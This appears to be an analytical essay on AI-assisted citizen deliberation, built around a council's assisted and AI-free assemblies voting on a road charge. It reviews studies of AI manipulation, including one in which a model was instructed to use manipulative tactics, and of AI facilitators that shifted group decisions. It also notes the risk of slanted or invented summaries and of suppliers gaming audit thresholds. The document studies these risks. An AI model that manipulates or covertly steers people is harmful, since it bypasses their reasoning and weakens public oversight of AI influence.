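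Bengio and colleagues propose testing their own assumptions by training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would establish much less. Even if 3,000 randomly sampled predictors included no dangerous ones, the dangerous share could still be up to about 1 in 1,000.

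## What to do when assisted and AI-free groups disagree

Suppose the council convenes 28 assisted and 28 AI-free assemblies of 50 members each, and no AI influence leaks between them. The assisted assemblies give the road charge 62% support and the AI-free ones give it 54%. The 8-point difference has a 95% interval from about 1 to 15 points.

If the AI had no effect, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The council can therefore be fairly confident that the AI's material raised support, though the increase could be anywhere from 2 to 14 points. If the charge needs 60% to pass, the AI also changed the outcome, because the charge passes on the assisted votes and fails on the AI-free ones. The evidence that it fails without AI is stronger than the evidence that it passes with AI. The interval for the AI-free vote ends at about 59%, just below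 the threshold, but if true support with the AI were 60%, the council would still see 62% or more about one time in five.

The result doesn't show how the AI raised support. Its briefings may have corrected a common belief that the charge would cost commuters twice as much as it really would, or they may have exaggerated how many children traffic fumes make ill. Either could produce the gap between 62% and 54%, and drawing lots can't separate the effects of good and bad arguments within the same briefing.

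### Informing and manipulating

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. *Rational persuasion* gives people facts, reasons and evidence, and succeeds only if these survive their scrutiny. *Manipulation* deliberately gets around people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information. It wrongs people even when it fails (*process harm*). If it succeeds and the new belief or behaviour is against the person's interests, it also causes *outcome harm*. A briefing can also mislead people by accident, which isn't manipulation under this definition, but the council would still have to worry about it.

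In nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. The researchers instructed some versions to use manipulative tactics. A control group read information cards instead. The researchers called their measure of changes in belief and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, because participants might have been responding to sound arguments as well as to tricks. The council's 8 points could also reflect either.

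Akbulut and colleagues also found that the frequency of manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how much people changed. So a reviewer who finds three dubious passages in the council's briefings can't tell from the count how many of the 8 points those passages caused.

In another experiment, staff could correct the AI's briefings, add the arguments it left out, and give the new version to 28 more assemblies. Support near 62% would suggest that sound information had produced the gap, while support near 54% would suggest that the errors and omissions had. A result of 58% would not distinguish between these explanations, because the comparison would again be uncertain by about 7 points either way.

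### What AI assistance does to groups

In studies of group discussions, AI has sometimes improved the discussion, sometimes steered the group and sometimes had no effect. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of small groups, usually of five, each wrote a private paragraph about a political question. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The machine combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and showed the leading statements to the members, who ranked them, criticised the winner in writing and then ranked revised versions.

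In 75 of the groups, a sixth person competed against the machine as mediator and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and their statements didn't go through a round of criticism.

How people's opinions changed matters more to the council than which statement they liked. The researchers scored agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The average score rose by about 8 points after mediation by the machine. It didn't change among 372 other people, who only read and rated one another's opinions. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because those people had no mediator at all. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds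 that the human mediator won.

They also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. The share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, which would have reversed a majority vote. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. Every group used the machine, so we can't tell from the assembly how much opinions would have changed without it.

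The researchers checked for slant by testing whether people moved further towards a position when more of their group's statements leaned that way. They found no significant relationship. This is some reassurance, but the test relies on differences between groups. If the machine had slanted every group's statements by the same amount, the test would have missed it, whereas a comparison with AI-free groups could have revealed it.

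#### What the critics say, and what the developers concede

*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two more specific criticisms. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of what to optimise, the training data and the method of combining rankings all build in a view of what deliberation is for.

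Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this. They say that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair summary without sharing every view in it. They also found that the revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, while minorities made up 29% of members on average. That is a good answer to the charge that the machine favors majorities, but it doesn't fully answer Volpe, because a system designed to win endorsement may still select wording that nobody objects to. For example, a statement about the road charge that everyone can accept might leave out whether to introduce the charge.

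The developers are more cautious about the machine's prospects in a paper for an April 2025 workshop at the Knight First Amendment Institute. They suggest that a thousand people could deliberate at 100 tables of ten, with the machine combining the tables' statements in stages. But they acknowledge that people would struggle to check whether a statement about a thousand opinions was faithful to them or partly based on invented ones. The model that predicts rankings may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, so the developers propose letting members see and correct its predictions. They assume that members report their opinions sincerely, and leave open whether people would still do so when the political stakes are real.

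The developers also say that the machine's statements should be proposals that people can reject, not binding policy. This preserves the members' right to decide, but the AI can still influence their decisions. All members of the council's assisted assemblies were free to reject the briefings, and support was still 8 points higher than in the AI-free ones.

#### The case for AI facilitation

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue broadly for using AI to help large numbers of citizens deliberate. Some of the best evidence they gather concerns AI that contributes no arguments. In one experiment, an AI suggested more considerate wording to people arguing about politics. Their conversations improved, but their policy views didn't shift. In another, a chatbot asked people to explain the arguments for their own position without giving them new information, and their positions became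 less extreme. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the AI Reflector improved discussions without changing how far opinions moved overall.

Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that finds agreement among people's own statements from AI that writes the agreement for them. They consider the second kind more likely to replace human deliberation. The council's AI goes further than either kind because it supplies the facts and arguments.

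They also describe a "bias blind spot". In experiments with chatbots that were equally biased in opposite directions, people thought the one that agreed with them was unbiased and the other was biased. Asking members whether the briefings seemed fair would therefore be a poor way to detect slant. Enríquez and colleagues seem right to concede that their evidence shows AI assistance can work in carefully designed settings, not that it already does so reliably.

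#### One gap that is an improvement and one that looks like steering

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 138 groups of three that had to choose the best of three job candidates. For each candidate, every member saw four ratings shared with the whole group and two that nobody else saw. Members had to pool their private information to identify the best candidate. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and questioned early agreement. The AI didn't have access to the ratings or the answer.

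All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with the AI and only 32.6% of those without it. This gap is three times the council's, and it is an improvement. Groups free of the AI's influence usually failed. A group succeeded only if it was unanimous, and the AI made unanimity more likely, so some of the gain may have come from greater agreement rather than better judgement. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), however, reports a similar experiment, with 281 groups choosing a city for a sporting event, in which an AI facilitator led members to share more information but had no significant effect on their final decisions.

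*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* reports a different kind of gap. In the larger of its two studies, 225 groups of three divided real money between charities. AI facilitators made no significant difference to how far members agreed. But the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with one kind of AI facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with another. The researchers think the facilitators may have given unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them. Participants preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although they didn't share turns more equally. The researchers hadn't designed the study to test individual charities, so the exact figures need confirmation.

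The researchers could call the gap in the hiring task an improvement because the task had a correct answer. There is no correct way to divide money between charities, and no correct answer to whether to charge drivers. But some beliefs about the charge can be checked, such as how much a typical commuter would pay. The council could test members on these after the vote. If the assisted members know no more than the AI-free ones, better information is less likely to have produced the 8 points.

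### Whether 54% describes the wrong world

Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions because an oracle's answer that assumes nobody reads it describes the wrong world once people have read it. The objection extends to AI-free assemblies, because the city as a whole does use the AI. If the objection is right, it would undermine the AI-free figure before the council decides how to use that figure.

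Heitzig wants an answer that remains true after people have read it. Bengio and colleagues similarly let their predictor release a forecast only if it would make the same forecast after accounting for the effect of the release. But several forecasts may meet this condition.

In the earlier example of a founder whose investors read the forecast for her start-up, 10% and 90% both meet this condition. 80% also meets it but is unstable, because a slightly different announcement would start a drift towards 10% or 90%. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of numbers so that it doesn't choose between them.

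It isn't enough to require that the outcome fall inside the reported set. The set containing only 10% passes that test, and so does the set containing only 90%, so the oracle would still have a choice. The full range from 0% to 100% always passes but is useless. Heitzig therefore requires a set *C* that satisfies

*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }.

Here *C*′ is any part of the set that readers might settle on, including none of it, and *f*(*C*′) is the chance of success if they act on that part. The set must contain the chance that results from each such part, and no other chances. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest one exists, so the oracle's answer is fully determined.

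In Heitzig's numerical version, the start-up has a 40% chance if the oracle makes no forecast. Announcing 40% lowers the chance to 31%, announcing 31% lowers it to about 23%, and further rounds bring it closer to 10%. The smallest set covers everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. It omits 80% and 90% because these rounds would never reach them when they start from no forecast. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule, which must include each individual forecast that would come true if announced, and this gives a range from 10% to 90%.

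Designers have to pick one of these rules, which gives them some of the discretion the oracle would otherwise have. That is still an improvement, because they can make the choice publicly before anyone asks a question. The choice still matters, because a founder would act very differently on "10% to 26%, perhaps up to 40%" than on "10% to 90%".

A defender of the counterfactual can accept all of this as an account of forecasting, but reply that the council is using the 54% to judge how much authority the 62% vote has as a decision by the residents, not to make a forecast. That judgment requires a comparison with a world in which the AI stayed out. Courts make similar comparisons. If a carer pressed an elderly man to change his will, a judge may ask what he would have written otherwise, even though the carer was in fact involved.

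Heitzig's method needs the same baseline, because every set meeting the condition contains the outcome that would follow if the oracle said nothing.

The reply answers the objection, but it doesn't show that the AI-free group's 54% should override the assisted group's 62%. A judge wouldn't restore the old will merely because the carer had influenced the man. If the carer had truthfully told him that his son was already rich, the new will might express his wishes better. Similarly, the AI-free vote shows that 8 points of support need a justification, and whether they have one depends on the briefings.

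### Four uses of the AI-free result

The council could treat the AI-free result as binding, use it to audit the AI, order a human review when the gap is large, or show residents both results and let them choose. No experiment appears to have compared these options.

If the AI-free result binds the council, the charge fails. The city loses everything the assisted members learned, including any correction of false beliefs. The "natural shifts" objective has the same weakness. The city may gain some trust, since *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would facilitate, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. But campaigners and the AI's supplier would have a strong reason to get their arguments into the AI-free assemblies, since only those votes would count. Noise in the AI-free result would also directly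 cause some wrong decisions. If AI-free support were really 64%, a set of 28 assemblies would still put it below 60% about 5% of the time, and a set of six would do so about 22% of the time.

If the council uses the result only as an audit, the assisted vote stands and the road charge passes. The council then uses the gap to judge the AI and improve it. The city keeps the AI's help but has no protection if the briefings were misleading this time. A supplier that loses its contract when gaps are large would do best to provide an AI that never changes anyone's mind, even about a plain error, so the council should examine why each gap arose instead of just penalising its size. Random error does less harm here than in the other uses, because the council can wait for more evidence before judging the AI. The standard error of the gap is about 3.5 points for one issue and 1.1 for the average of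 ten, though opposite slants could cancel out in that average.

With a review rule, the city would suspend the decision whenever the gap between the groups exceeded a set size, such as 5 points, while reviewers examined the briefings and the AI's answers to members. The city would lose time and have to pay the reviewers. A supplier would gain by keeping its AI's influence just under 5 points, and anyone who wanted to delay a decision would gain by widening the gap. Reviewers might also condemn a briefing because they dislike the charge. This risk would be smaller if people on both sides of the issue judged the briefings' accuracy before learning the votes.

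With 28 assisted and 28 AI-free assemblies, an AI with no effect would trigger a review about 15% of the time, and an AI with an 8-point effect would fail to trigger one about 19% of the time. With six of each, an AI with no effect would trigger a review half the time.

The last option is to bring members of both kinds of assembly together, give them both results and both sets of briefings, and hold another vote. The nearest evidence is in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, 181 people considered policies such as a higher minimum wage, and all of them encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had explored a display of other people's views and experiences found the decisions more legitimate and trusted them more, but they weren't consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed. The result supports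 this option only indirectly, because participants saw other people's experiences rather than votes taken with and without an AI.

A second vote requires another meeting, and its result is no longer free of the AI's influence. It also gives power to whoever explains the gap to the members. Even publishing the numbers could sway them. In the earlier example of voters who like to join the winning side, announcing 54% produces 56.4% support, while announcing 62% produces 61.2%. The order or prominence of the two figures could then decide whether the charge reaches 60%. Members may also treat the 8-point gap as exact, so the council should tell them that the AI's effect could be from about 1 to 15 points.

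### Which use suits the road charge

The best choice depends on what each possible mistake would cost. The city could adopt a charge that residents supported only because the briefings misled them, or reject one that they supported because the briefings informed them. Let *A* be the cost of the mistaken adoption, *B* the cost of the mistaken rejection, and *q* the probability that the briefings informed people. Following the assisted vote has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *A*, and following the AI-free vote has an expected cost of *q* × *B*. The assisted vote is the better guide when

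*q* > *A* / (*A* + *B*).

Suppose first that the council is voting on a six-month trial that it can cancel. A mistaken trial would cost £1 million, but rejecting a good one would lose a £4 million government grant. The council should follow the assisted vote if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the briefings informed people. Now suppose it is voting on a permanent charge with a twenty-year contract. Mistakenly adopting the charge would cost £20 million, and mistakenly rejecting it would still cost £4 million. The council should then be more than 83% sure that the briefings informed people before it relies on the assisted vote alone.

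The table gives the expected cost of each use when *q* is 50%, assuming that a review costs £0.3 million and a second vote £0.6 million. The ordinary review and the second vote are each wrong 20% of the time, whether the briefings are sound or misleading. The strict review lets the AI-free result stand unless the reviewers are satisfied that the briefings were sound. Its reviewers approve a misleading briefing only 5% of the time but reject a sound one 30% of the time.

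| Use of the AI-free result | Six-month trial | Permanent charge |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | £2.0 million | £2.0 million |
| Audit only | £0.5 million | £10.0 million |
| Ordinary review | £0.8 million | £2.7 million |
| Strict review | £0.9 million | £1.4 million |
| Second vote after seeing both | £1.1 million | £3.0 million |

For the trial, the council should let the assisted vote stand and use the AI-free result to audit it. The trial will also let residents experience the charge directly, which is better evidence about it than any briefing.

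For the permanent charge, the strict review is best. The ordinary review does worse than obeying the AI-free vote, because it would approve too many misleading briefings when that mistake is five times as bad as the other. These results assume that *q* is 50%, but with the same weighting and error rates, the strict review remains the best of the five options for any *q* between about 34% and 88%. A second vote would beat it only if the members were wrong less than 7% of the time, and there is no evidence that they would be that reliable.

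These figures treat the briefings as either wholly sound or wholly misleading, but the 8-point gap may come from a mixture of sound and misleading parts. The charge needs 6 of those points to reach 60%, so the reviewers have to judge whether the sound parts account for at least that many. They probably can't judge this to the nearest point. If they remain unsure, the council could run the charge as a trial instead of making it permanent, so that adopting it by mistake would do much less harm.

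The council should settle all of this before the draw. Once it has published the 62% and 54% results, supporters of the charge will want the AI-free result to be only an audit, and opponents will want it to be binding.
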